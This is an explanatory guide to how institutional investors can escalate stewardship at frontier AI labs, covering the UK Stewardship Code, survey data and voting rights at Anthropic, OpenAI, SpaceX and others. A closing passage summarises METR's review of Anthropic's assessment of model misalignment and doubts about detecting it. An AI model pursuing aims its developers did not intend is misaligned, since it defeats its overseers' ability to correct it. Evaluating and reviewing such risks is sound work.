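# Investor escalation at frontier AI labs: which stewardship steps work without effective votes

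## What an escalation ladder is and where its steps come from

An escalation ladder is a planned series of steps that an institutional investor takes to change a company that has not addressed its concerns. It usually starts with a private conversation, moves on to votes and public criticism, and ends with selling the shares or refusing to hold them. Each step is harder on the company or the investor than the one before, and the investor takes it only when the previous step has failed. Pension funds and fund managers developed these ladders for publicly listed companies, whose shareholders elect the board. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, fit that description poorly because founders, a trust or a nonprofit foundation usually hold control, and outside investors have few votes that could decide anything. Which steps these investors can still use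 depends on what each step needs to work.

### Stewardship and the investment chain

Escalation is part of stewardship, which is how investors allocate, oversee and influence the capital they manage for other people. A voluntary code from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator of company reporting and audit, is a common reference for what stewardship involves. Investors who sign it, in Britain and abroad, report on their stewardship every year. Much of that work is engagement, which is contact with a company to get a specific change. Escalation begins when engagement has not produced that change.

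When a worker pays into a pension, the pension fund, as asset owner, decides how to invest the money and often hires an asset manager to pick the shares, meet the company and cast the votes. The company's board answers to whoever holds those votes. Under the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* (2012), owners set expectations for stewardship and hold their managers to account, while managers are well placed to influence companies because they run the investments from day to day. The Code does not allow either to delegate its responsibility for stewardship.

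The chain matters for escalation because the party that wants a harder line may not be able to take it. An owner in a pooled fund, where many clients' money sits together, typically leaves voting to the manager. *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*, a 2022 study for the FRC by Tilba, Wilson and colleagues, found that some owners now check how managers intend to vote and can override them, and that others are moving to separate accounts to keep control.

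Investing in a private company often adds another intermediary. The investor may be a limited partner, which supplies money to a fund, while a general partner runs the fund and deals with the company. The FRC's *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026*, a guide with examples of good reporting, describes how StepStone, a private equity investor, had the chance to invest alongside a general partner in an American school transport company. StepStone had no votes in the company before it invested, but it could decline to invest. It questioned the general partner about child safety, argued for a formal risk committee, and committed money only once the company had one.

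### Why a step depends on the next one

A letter by itself does a board almost no harm, so its force depends on what the board thinks the investor will do if no answer arrives. Suppose a company would lose 10 units, in money or in management's freedom of action, by conceding a demand, and 30 if investors revolted against its directors at the annual meeting. A board that puts the chance of a revolt at one half expects to lose 15 by refusing, so it concedes. If it puts the chance at one in five, it expects to lose only 6, so it refuses.

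An investor's escalation can therefore fail because the board doubts that the investor will take the next step, or because it expects that step to do little damage. When a founder controls the vote, a protest vote does less damage even if the board is certain it will happen, because it cannot remove a director and mostly causes embarrassment.

This reasoning implies that escalation depends heavily on its last step, selling the holding. A strategy director at a large asset manager outside Britain told Tilba and colleagues that without a final resort "you are just going to be talking and talking with no outcome". But the head of responsible investment at another large manager thought that selling achieves little and shows that stewardship has already failed, and some asset owners objected that a sale passes the problem to somebody else. Only six of the 18 managers interviewed had ever sold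 a holding because escalation had failed. Index fund managers often cannot sell at all, because their funds hold whatever is in the index. Their threat has to come from votes that they will still be casting in twenty years, and a controlling shareholder weakens that threat.

Sometimes persuasion is enough. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, pressed the American gas exporter Cheniere over its lack of emissions targets, showed it what its peers were doing, and voted to re-elect its chair while asking for more talks. Cheniere then announced a methane target for 2027. According to Railpen's account, which the FRC reprints in its guide, the company already regarded methane as important to its competitiveness, particularly in Europe. Cheniere therefore had little reason to refuse, and the case is weak evidence of how companies respond to demands they have strong reasons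 to resist.

### The ordered list of 2012 and the principles of 2020

The usual order of the steps comes from Britain. The Institutional Shareholders Committee published a statement of investors' responsibilities in 2002 and turned it into a code in 2009. After the Walker Review of governance in financial institutions, the FRC took over the text and issued the first Stewardship Code in 2010. The FRC (2010) expected investors to have clear guidelines on when and how they would escalate "as a method of protecting and enhancing shareholder value".

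The 2012 edition dropped that phrase but kept the principle, with guidance that amounts to a ladder. Discussions should start in confidence. If the company does not respond constructively, investors should consider going further, for example by:

1. holding extra meetings with management about the concern;
2. raising it through the company's advisers;
3. seeing the chairman or other directors;
4. intervening together with other institutions;
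5. speaking publicly ahead of a general meeting;
6. filing resolutions and speaking at the meeting itself;
7. requisitioning a general meeting, in some cases to change the board.

The words "for example" mean that the list was never compulsory, and investors signed the Code on a "comply or explain" basis, so they could depart from any of it if they gave reasons. Still, the steps run broadly from private to public and from conversation to the use of legal rights. They leave out voting against management and selling shares, which most investors would now count as escalation. The Code covers voting against management under a separate principle, where the FRC recommends it after dialogue has failed and advises investors to warn the company beforehand. Selling appears only in a remark that the Code does not rule it out. The last three steps all involve a general meeting, which fits a document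 written for holders of shares in UK listed companies.

The FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2020* (2020) no longer includes the list of escalation steps. Signatories must now "apply and explain", which means they describe how they apply each principle and can no longer skip one by giving a reason. Four of the twelve principles for asset owners and managers concern dealings with issuers, meaning companies and others that issue securities. Principle 9 requires investors to engage with issuers to maintain or enhance the value of assets. Where "necessary", Principle 10 requires them to join collaborative engagement, and Principle 11 requires them to escalate their stewardship activities to influence issuers. Principle 12 covers the active exercise of rights and responsibilities, especially voting.

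Meeting the chair and going through a company's advisers, which both counted as escalation in 2012, became examples of ordinary engagement under Principle 9, while joint action moved to Principle 10. Principle 11 is a reporting duty that names no escalation tools and sets no order for using them. Signatories explain how they chose issues and set objectives for escalation, when they escalated and why they chose their approach, and how practice differed between funds, assets and countries. An investor who relies on managers can instead explain what it expects of them. On outcomes, signatories describe what the issuer changed, whether they met their objectives, how the result affected decisions to buy, sell or hold, and whether they altered their approach. The examples have to include failures. The FRC could therefore mark a report down for vagueness, but it would have little basis for objecting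 to the order of an investor's steps, such as going to the newspapers before writing to the chair.

The 2020 edition also covers investments other than listed shares. The FRC tells signatories to use whatever resources, rights and influence they have, "no matter how capital is invested". For bonds, it mentions seeking changes to contract terms and access to information under trust deeds. The Code's idea of stewardship therefore includes private stakes in AI labs, although its detailed expectations on voting apply only to listed equity.

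### Which steps investors take

Because the steps have no official order, investors' practice is a better guide to the ladder. Tilba and colleagues surveyed asset managers in July and August 2021 and used 51 responses, about half of them from firms managing less than £50 billion. They also interviewed 18 asset managers and nine asset owners. All the participants had applied to sign the 2020 Code and were waiting for the FRC's decision, so the sample probably leans towards investors who take stewardship seriously.

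| Escalation tool | Used in the past 1–2 years (%) | Planned for the next 1–2 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter writing | 90 | 95 |
| Voting against management recommendations | 85 | 90 |
| Collaboration with other investors | 80 | 85 |
| Voting against a director's re-election | 70 | 75 |
| Voting against the auditor's re-election | 55 | 65 |
| Attending the annual meeting in person | 40 | 60 |
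| Media statements on the record | 35 | 55 |
| Requisitioning a shareholder resolution | 30 | 45 |
| Media statements off the record | 25 | 40 |
| Sending a third party to the annual meeting | 15 | 30 |
| Class action | 10 | 25 |
| Requisitioning a shareholder meeting | 5 | 20 |

The researchers describe collaboration as the most used tool, but letters rank first in their figures. Small gaps mean little, since the percentages are all multiples of five and the study elsewhere gives 88% for votes against management. The steep drop from common tools to rare ones matters more. Nearly every manager sometimes writes letters and votes against management, but fewer than a third had filed a resolution and about one in twenty had called a meeting.

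Planned use exceeds past use for every step, and the largest increases are among the steps that fewer managers had tried. Part of the jump in attendance presumably reflects the end of pandemic restrictions. The rest is harder to believe, because managers can easily state an intention and not act on it, even in an anonymous survey. The figures also don't show which steps worked. Some respondents said they found it difficult to judge whether their engagement had been effective or to attribute a company's change to it.

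Two complaints from the same study are relevant to AI labs. Some managers said that ownership structure hinders engagement, particularly at big technology companies, where investors struggle to get meetings and see some of their proposals ignored. Smaller managers reported that companies sent them to sustainability staff with little authority, so even the first step of escalation can be unavailable to investors.

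Investors fill the gap in the Code with their own ladders. The head of sustainable investment at a small British manager described one with four levels. Level 1 is the dialogue the manager has with every company around its annual meeting. At level 2, the manager has identified a problem and raises it one to one by letter, email or telephone. Level 3 brings in other investors, and level 4 sets a deadline for the company to change. Another small manager sells automatically if the company does not change. Automatic rules make the threat to sell credible, because the board does not have to guess whether the investor will act, but they also force a sale when waiting might have served clients better.

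The asset owner Aegon UK has published an example of escalation in two steps, a year apart. In 2023 it backed a shareholder resolution at a multinational oil and gas company over concerns about the company's climate targets. Twelve months later it saw no credible change, and in April 2024 it asked its asset managers to vote against re-electing directors. Aegon disclosed a conflict of interest, as the oil company was also a client of its workplace pension business. Aegon describes its decision to escalate but does not report any change at the company.

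Two more cases in the FRC's guide show how much the way an escalation ends depends on what votes can do. RBC Wealth Management was in dispute for about two years with the board of Hipgnosis Songs Fund, a listed fund that owned song royalties. It voted against the fund's continuation and against the directors it held responsible, and met possible replacements before the annual meeting. New directors took over, and in 2024 RBC supported a much-improved cash offer for the fund. Castlefield, a smaller manager, watched another company's board shrink and lose its independence over six years, and campaigned for several of those years. The company added a director, but one with a large shareholding and ties to a business it had just bought, and Castlefield sold its shares. Both investors persisted, but only RBC describes a shareholder vote that put the board's position at stake.

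### The 2026 Code and the dispute over it

The FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, no longer has a separate principle for escalation. It cut the principles for owners and managers from twelve to six and replaced the old Principles 9, 10 and 11 with a single Principle 3 on engagement. Under the reporting prompts, signatories that have escalated still explain how and why when they report on engagement, market-wide risks and their external managers. Signatories also state whether any vote was part of an escalation. They can put a standing escalation policy in a separate disclosure, which they need to renew only every four years.

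The FRC gave its reasons in its *Feedback statement* (2025), arguing that investors should treat collaboration and escalation as tools rather than ends in themselves. Not every signatory has cause to escalate in a given year, and some engagements take several years to produce results. A principle that requires an annual account of escalation encourages signatories to find something to report. The consultation drew 182 written responses, and most respondents supported the merger.

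Fund managers had practical reasons to welcome the single principle. Their British trade body, the Investment Association (2025), said it offers "useful flexibility", matches the way firms already report and removes an incentive for unnecessary disclosure. The law firm A&O Shearman went a little further in its JD Supra commentary, *Financial Reporting Council consults on the UK Stewardship Code*, saying that a code that stresses escalation over other forms of engagement may defeat its own purpose.

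Professional bodies outside fund management saw the change as a step backwards. The Chartered IIA, which represents internal auditors, warned that without a dedicated principle firms might give escalation a lower priority or interpret it inconsistently. In *The Institute's response to the UK Stewardship Code consultation*, the Chartered Governance Institute also called for the principles to stay separate.

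Both camps assume that the wording of the Code affects what investors do. Cheffins and Reddy (2026), in *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement*, doubt it. They note that the short codes of 2010 and 2012 failed to increase engagement, that a 2018 government review suggested abolishing the Code unless it changed fundamentally, and that the long, detailed 2020 version apparently did little better. They think redrafting the Code cannot fix the structure of share ownership or mainstream institutions' weak incentives to engage. Savva, in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, views the new reporting format more favourably but also expects a minimal effect, because enforcement still depends on clients noticing and punishing poor stewardship.

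The evidence that the 2020 Code improved engagement is weak. In the survey by Tilba and colleagues, 77% of managers said the Code had made engagement moderately or very much better, and none said worse, but these were applicants judging their own work, and the survey did not include the companies. If a separate escalation principle achieved little, removing it may do little harm. The critics' concern about inconsistent reporting is more plausible, because asset owners use these reports to choose and monitor managers, and scattered prompts make escalation harder to compare. A proper test isn't possible yet because 2026 is a transition year. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*, existing signatories who submit a report this year keep their status, so none will lose their place on the list for saying too little about escalation.

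### What each step presupposes

The Code sets no order for escalation, but for an investor in an AI lab that matters less than the rights that the traditional order assumes. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international investor network, raised a version of this problem in its comments on the 2026 guidance, urging the FRC to recognise that escalation depends on context and to add examples from outside listed equity. Bond investors already use a shorter ladder, with no annual meeting and rarely a vote. Some told Tilba and colleagues that when a borrower keeps ignoring their concerns, they sell their holdings or decline to take part.

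The table below lists the steps in a common order. It is based on the 2012 list, but combines all private contact into one step and adds the votes, lawsuits and sales that the list omits. Investors can change the order, and many take several steps at once.

| Step | Right or resource it presupposes | What the board risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private meetings and letters | Access to someone with authority; enough knowledge to make a precise demand | Little, unless it expects a further step |
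| 2. Joint engagement | Other investors with the same demand; legal room to coordinate | A larger block of votes or capital against it |
| 3. Public statement | Facts the investor is free to disclose; an audience that matters to the company | Its standing with customers, staff, lenders or regulators |
| 4. Vote against directors or management | Shares with votes; enough other votes outside the controller's hands | Directors' seats or, in a controlled company, their reputation |
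| 5. Shareholder resolution or call for a general meeting | A holding that meets the legal threshold; a meeting that must hear the proposal | A public count of dissent and sometimes a binding decision |
| 6. Legal action | A right that the company has arguably breached; standing to sue; money and time | A court order, damages or forced disclosure |
| 7. Refusing new money, exclusion or sale | Freedom to stay out or, for a sale, transferable shares and a buyer | Scarcer or dearer capital, if it still needs to raise any |

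## Finding out what rights a stake in an AI lab carries

Before choosing a step, an investor should list what its holding allows. Two investors with the same sum in the same lab can be in very different positions. One may appoint a director, while the other owns a slice of a fund whose manager has never met the lab's chief executive. Most of the answers are in the company's charter, its prospectus if it has one, and the contract under which the investor bought its stake. The investor can put six questions to these documents, in this order:

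1. Which entity does the investor own part of? Nobody can buy shares in xAI any more, because SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Anyone who wants to influence xAI as a shareholder has to do so through a rocket and satellite company.
2. Which share class does it hold? Shares in one company can have the same claim on profits and very different votes.
3. Does it hold the shares itself, or through a fund or a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a company whose only business is to own one investment?
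4. On which matters can the holder vote, and who can outvote it?
5. What information does the company owe the holder, and may the holder pass it on?
6. Who elects and removes the directors?

An investor can save work by first checking who holds the shares. If a fund holds them, the votes belong to the fund's manager, so the investor should find out what it can ask of the manager instead of counting votes at the lab.

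### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic is a good example for practising the second question because it has published more about its structure than any other lab that started as a private company. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The company set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and investors had bought 1.127 billion shares when the offering closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026).

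The five classes appear on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the division of board seats from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
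| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers whatever goes to shareholders as a body, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange gets Class A. Anthropic warns these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

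A large stake may carry no general vote, as Anthropic's Class N stock shows. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the underwriters' extra shares, and neither has a general vote. The seven companies that bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering, among them Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N. Many of these holders have other ways to be heard. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion of further financing on certain conditions, and Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. A pension fund has no contract of this kind. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares lack, but found no sign that any supplier had used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

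A Class N share generally turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The sale adds a voter without reducing the founders' votes, so the existing Class A holders bear all the dilution.

### What 5% of Class A is worth in votes

Suppose all the outstanding Class A shares together carry V votes. The charter gives the single Class F share F votes, enough to make up 50.1% of the total:

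F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V.

The total is therefore about 2.004V. A holder of 5% of Class A has 0.05V votes, or about 2.5% of the general vote. The holder has no say over the trust's four directors. Even if every Class A holder voted the same way, they would cast V votes against the founders' 1.004V and lose.

In practice the founders' lead is wider, because some shareholders never vote while the Class F share keeps its full weight. If holders cast 80% of the Class A votes, the Class F share carries 1.004 / 1.804, or almost 56%, of the votes cast. The co-founders also own ordinary Class A stock, about 240 million shares each according to Lichtenberg.

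By a rough estimate, the seven founders' Class A shares give them another 7% of the general vote. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic's charitable fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the stock, which implies some 17 billion shares in all. Subtracting the fund's 5% and the Amazon and Google stakes leaves Class A with at most about 67% of the stock, or 11.3 billion shares. The founders' 1.7 billion shares would then be about 15% of Class A. That brings their share of the general vote to between 57% and 58% and leaves roughly 42% for everybody else. On the same estimate, all the shares sold in the offering together carry about 5% of the general vote, and a 5% holding of Class A would have cost around $47 billion at the offer price.

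Class N sales would reduce the voting share of the investor with 5% of Class A. By the same estimate, if Amazon and Google sold their whole stakes to unaffiliated buyers, Class A would grow from about 67% of the stock to about 95%. The investor would then have about 3.5% of Class A, and its share of the general vote would drop from 2.5% to about 1.8%.

The Class F share does not count in one kind of vote. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives each class a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's own powers, preferences or special rights. Outside holders of Class A could block an amendment that would harm their class in this way, and Class N holders would get a vote on one that would harm theirs. Investors will probably not use this right often, because the Delaware Supreme Court has read the rule narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, it refused a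 class vote on an amendment that protected officers from certain lawsuits, because the right to sue them was not a special right of the class.

### When the founders disagree

The founders' company votes its Class F share as a majority of its seven members decide, so any four of them can control the share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A votes divide 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 60%.

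In a deadlock, every Class A vote counts about double. An investor with 5% of Class A controls 5% of the vote instead of 2.5%, and outside shareholders could defeat management. But seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock requires an abstention, a choice among more than two options, or a departure that leaves an even number of members. An investor can't plan on any of these, although a public quarrel among the founders would be a reason to revisit the rule.

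The founders' control can also end. Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A would then have the whole general vote, and an investor with 5% of Class A would have 5% of that vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of his or her shares and still keep a say in the Class F vote, so the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their equity will not end their control sooner. The trust's share has no expiry date, so public shareholders would still elect only three of the seven directors after Class F disappeared.

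### The trust and the employees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of a mission guardian, a body that has power over a company's board and is meant to use that power for a mission rather than for profit. Anthropic created the trust's share class when it closed its Series C funding round. Anthropic says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company and make them independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. Lawyers who helped draft the arrangements explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. The trustees have had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. People disagree about whether mission guardians protect anybody.

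Shareholders have no vote on who the trustees are. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority and give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and one of the five places was vacant at the time of the offering. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the trustees have no authority over daily operations or strategy, and that their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. They therefore could not reverse a particular product release if an investor complained to them about it. The trustees also need an additional approval to fill one of the four trust seats.

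Class E shares give employees no general vote and no money, only a vote on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Before the filing, a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), had described the plan as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The vote extends to some decisions of the trustees. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Employees may therefore hold the deciding vote when founders and trustees clash. Outside investors hold no Class E shares. They can try to persuade the employees who do, but their own shares carry no rights that would help.

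Before the listing, outside investors may have had more power over the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post on the charter in force that autumn, loops (2026) found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. But the writer presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. An investor should not rely on that power now without checking the current agreement. If it requires a large majority of the general vote, nobody can reach that without the founders.

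### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a single body chooses the whole board. Until 2025, the directors of a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and investors in the subsidiary did not elect them. In November 2023, those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed the decision after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Neither investors nor employees had a vote on either decision, but the company could not run without its employees.

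In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights and does not depend on the size of its stake. At the restructuring the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding has changed those percentages but has not given the new investors the Foundation's rights.

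Microsoft had the larger stake of the two, yet it cannot elect a director, and in July 2024 it gave up its non-voting observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Its influence comes mostly from commercial contracts, under which it uses OpenAI's technology and sells it computing services. Anthropic's suppliers also rely on their commercial contracts for influence. Other investors have whatever rights they negotiated when they bought. These rights differ between funding rounds and are mostly confidential, so an investor has to read its own agreement rather than rely on another shareholder's account.

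The planned listing will change some of these answers. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and has not set a date. Under American rules, a company can keep its draft documents private while the regulator reviews them, but must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Public buyers will therefore have about two weeks, or slightly longer, to study the share classes. Current holders have more time and should find out now which class their shares will convert into, how long they must wait before selling, and which of their contractual rights end on listing.

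### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed in June. xAI had bought the social network X less than a year before that purchase, so SpaceX's shareholders own a mixed business. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A shareholder who wants SpaceX to be more careful with AI therefore also owns part of a supplier to a rival lab.

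SpaceX has a conventional dual-class structure with an added protection for Musk's control of the board. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares have one vote and Class B shares have ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own. Musk fills those seats as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the remaining seats as long as he has most of the combined vote. The charter also provides for nonvoting Class C shares, which SpaceX can use to pay staff or buy other companies without reducing his share of the votes.

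Before SpaceX's offering, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported from the filing. If *a* is Class A's fraction of all votes, then 0.123*a* + 0.936(1 − *a*) = 0.851, so Class A carried about 10.5% of the votes. A holder of 5% of Class A would have had about 0.5% of the combined vote, a fifth of what the same percentage of Class A gives at Anthropic. The shares sold in June raised that 0.5% slightly.

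Musk's own positions are even more secure, because only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In effect, he would have to vote against himself, as fund overseers complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) described.

SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies under Nasdaq's rules, because one holder or group at each has more than half of the votes for directors. Such companies do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. SpaceX said it intended to use such exemptions. An investor who plans to appeal to the independent directors should therefore check how many there are and which committees they sit on.

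SpaceX also makes it harder for shareholders to go to court. Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the company's terms send some shareholder disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and restrict where shareholders can bring claims. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, while Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware ones. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Few pension funds own 3% of a company this size. An investor that regards a lawsuit as its last resort should read the bylaws before buying to see whether it could sue.

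### Alphabet, Meta and the labs that remain private

Two other frontier developers, Alphabet and Meta, have been listed for years, and their founders still control them. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares and together have slightly more than half of the votes. Their majority is smaller than Musk's and depends on the two of them voting the same way. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60% of the votes through ten-vote shares. Investors can buy shares in either company on any trading day and receive full public accounts, but many Alphabet shareholders own Class C shares and could not vote even if the founders disagreed.

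Several other developers, including Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China and Safe Superintelligence in the United States, have no public shares. An outside investor's rights at these companies depend on a private agreement with the company or on the fund that made the investment.

An investor can also try to influence a lab by voting its shares in a company that owns part of the lab. Amazon, which owns more of Anthropic than Google does, has one class of shares and no controlling holder, so its shareholders can vote out directors. Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, is in a similar position. A pension fund without effective votes at a lab may therefore have them at a company that invests in it. But neither Amazon nor Microsoft elects the lab's directors, so even after a successful campaign, the company would still have to bargain with the lab through its contracts.

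### A lead investor and a pension fund two layers away

In a private company, rights depend heavily on who negotiated the investment. The lead investor in a funding round sets the price and most of the terms, and it usually buys preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares if somebody sells the company or it fails. Three kinds of right often come with it:

- a board seat, or a vote with other preferred holders on who fills one;
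- consent rights, which let preferred holders block certain acts, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank above theirs or changing the charter to their disadvantage;
- information rights, typically annual and quarterly accounts, a budget and some access to management, and often only for holders above a minimum size.

Many agreements also let the investor buy part of any new share issue to keep its percentage. A lead investor with this package can raise a concern at a board meeting and support it with the company's own figures. But a director owes loyalty to the company and can't simply carry out a fund's instructions, and confidentiality terms usually stop an investor from publishing what it learns.

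Anthropic's arrangements before its listing show how such rights work and how they can shrink. According to loops, preferred holders elected one of the seven directors, common shareholders elected two, and the trust had the other four seats, one of them vacant. The board could issue new stock by simple majority, but anti-dilution terms took effect if the preferred holders' director had not approved certain stock issues, such as those for a new employee share plan. The director could therefore make such an issue more expensive but not stop it. An earlier charter had gone further, requiring the approval of either that director or 61% of the board for a list of matters in a confidential agreement.

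After the listing, shareholders elect three directors in the general vote and the trust elects four. The trust kept its number of seats, but the founders can now use Class F shares to fill the seat that preferred investors used to fill. In exchange for that seat, the investors got shares they can sell. An investor in OpenAI or another private lab can expect a similar exchange, since preferred stock normally converts into ordinary shares at a listing and most private information rights end then too. The best time to use a consent right is therefore before the company goes public.

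A pension fund that invested through a fund is in a much weaker position. Suppose it is a limited partner with 1% of a venture fund, and the fund owns 0.5% of a lab. Multiplying the two percentages gives its look-through stake, the part of the lab that belongs to it economically:

0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

This stake is 0.005% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, it would have been worth about $48 million before the venture fund's fees and its manager's share of the profit. A pension fund's trustees would take that sum seriously, but the lab would have no reason to know that the pension fund exists, because the lab's shareholder register shows the venture fund.

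The venture fund may hold its 0.5% indirectly, by owning a tenth of a special-purpose vehicle that owns 5% of the lab. The pension fund's look-through stake is still 0.005% (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05), but there are now two managers between it and the company. The vehicle's manager votes the shares, if they carry votes, and receives whatever information the lab sends. The pension fund can ask the venture fund to request a particular vote from that manager, but either manager may refuse unless the contracts provide otherwise.

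An investor's claim through a vehicle may not be valid. SmartAsset, a financial information site, warned that vehicles and private deals in Anthropic's shares before the listing were opaque and could leave buyers unsure what they owned. According to Forge Global, which runs a market in private company shares, Anthropic cautioned against any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, that it had not approved. Holders of vehicles in labs that remain private still face the same uncertainty. An investor whose vehicle bought without the company's consent should confirm that its claim is valid before escalating, because a complaint would draw attention to the purchase.

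An investor can hold a larger look-through stake through a listed company than through a venture fund. A pension fund with 0.1% of Alphabet has a look-through stake of 0.0134% in Anthropic, because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. That is more than twice the stake in the venture fund example, but it carries no general vote at Anthropic either. A look-through stake measures how much money an investor has at risk in a lab. The steps open to the investor depend on the share class and the contracts.

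The table gives the starting position at each lab for an investor without special contractual rights.

| Lab | Who elects the board | Votes of an ordinary outside holder | Information available | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; the founders can decide the other three | Class A: 49.9% of the general vote, shared with the founders' own Class A; Class N: none | Public filings | Whether the shares are A or N; whether Class F is still in force |
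| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director | None on directors; other votes depend on the shares and contract | Whatever the contract provides, until the listing documents are public | Which class the shares convert into, and which rights end on listing |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through Class B and the combined vote | Class A: about a tenth of the combined vote before the offering | Public filings, covering xAI as part of a larger group | Arbitration terms and minimum holdings for lawsuits |
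| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Class A: one per share, in the minority; Class C: none | Public filings | Whether the shares are A or C |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Class A: one per share, in the minority | Public filings | How large the independent vote is |
| Labs that remain private | Depends on the charter and investor agreements | Often none for investors in a fund or vehicle | Often only what the fund's manager passes on | Who is on the shareholder register, and what the manager must do on request |

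## Setting demands and deadlines, then talking and writing in private

A demand is more useful to an investor if it is easy to check whether the lab has met it. If the investor asks a lab to take safety seriously, the managers will answer that they already do. The investor can't show that they have refused, so it never has a clear reason to escalate. If it asks the lab to publish an outside review of its risk report by 30 September 2027, anyone can check on 1 October whether the lab has published it.

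For outsiders to check whether a company has met a demand, the demand needs to state what must be done, who must do it and by when. The actions that are easiest to check are often paperwork, though, and a company can publish a document without changing anything else. The investor can limit this problem by specifying what the document must cover and the terms on which any reviewer must work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published several reviews of Anthropic in 2026 that show how much those terms matter.

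### What to ask for in an outside review

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of the August 2026 report covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk in July had probably been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

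An investor that had asked Anthropic only for "an outside review" would have had to accept the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, although its terms were weak. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but an investor could not have relied on that beforehand.

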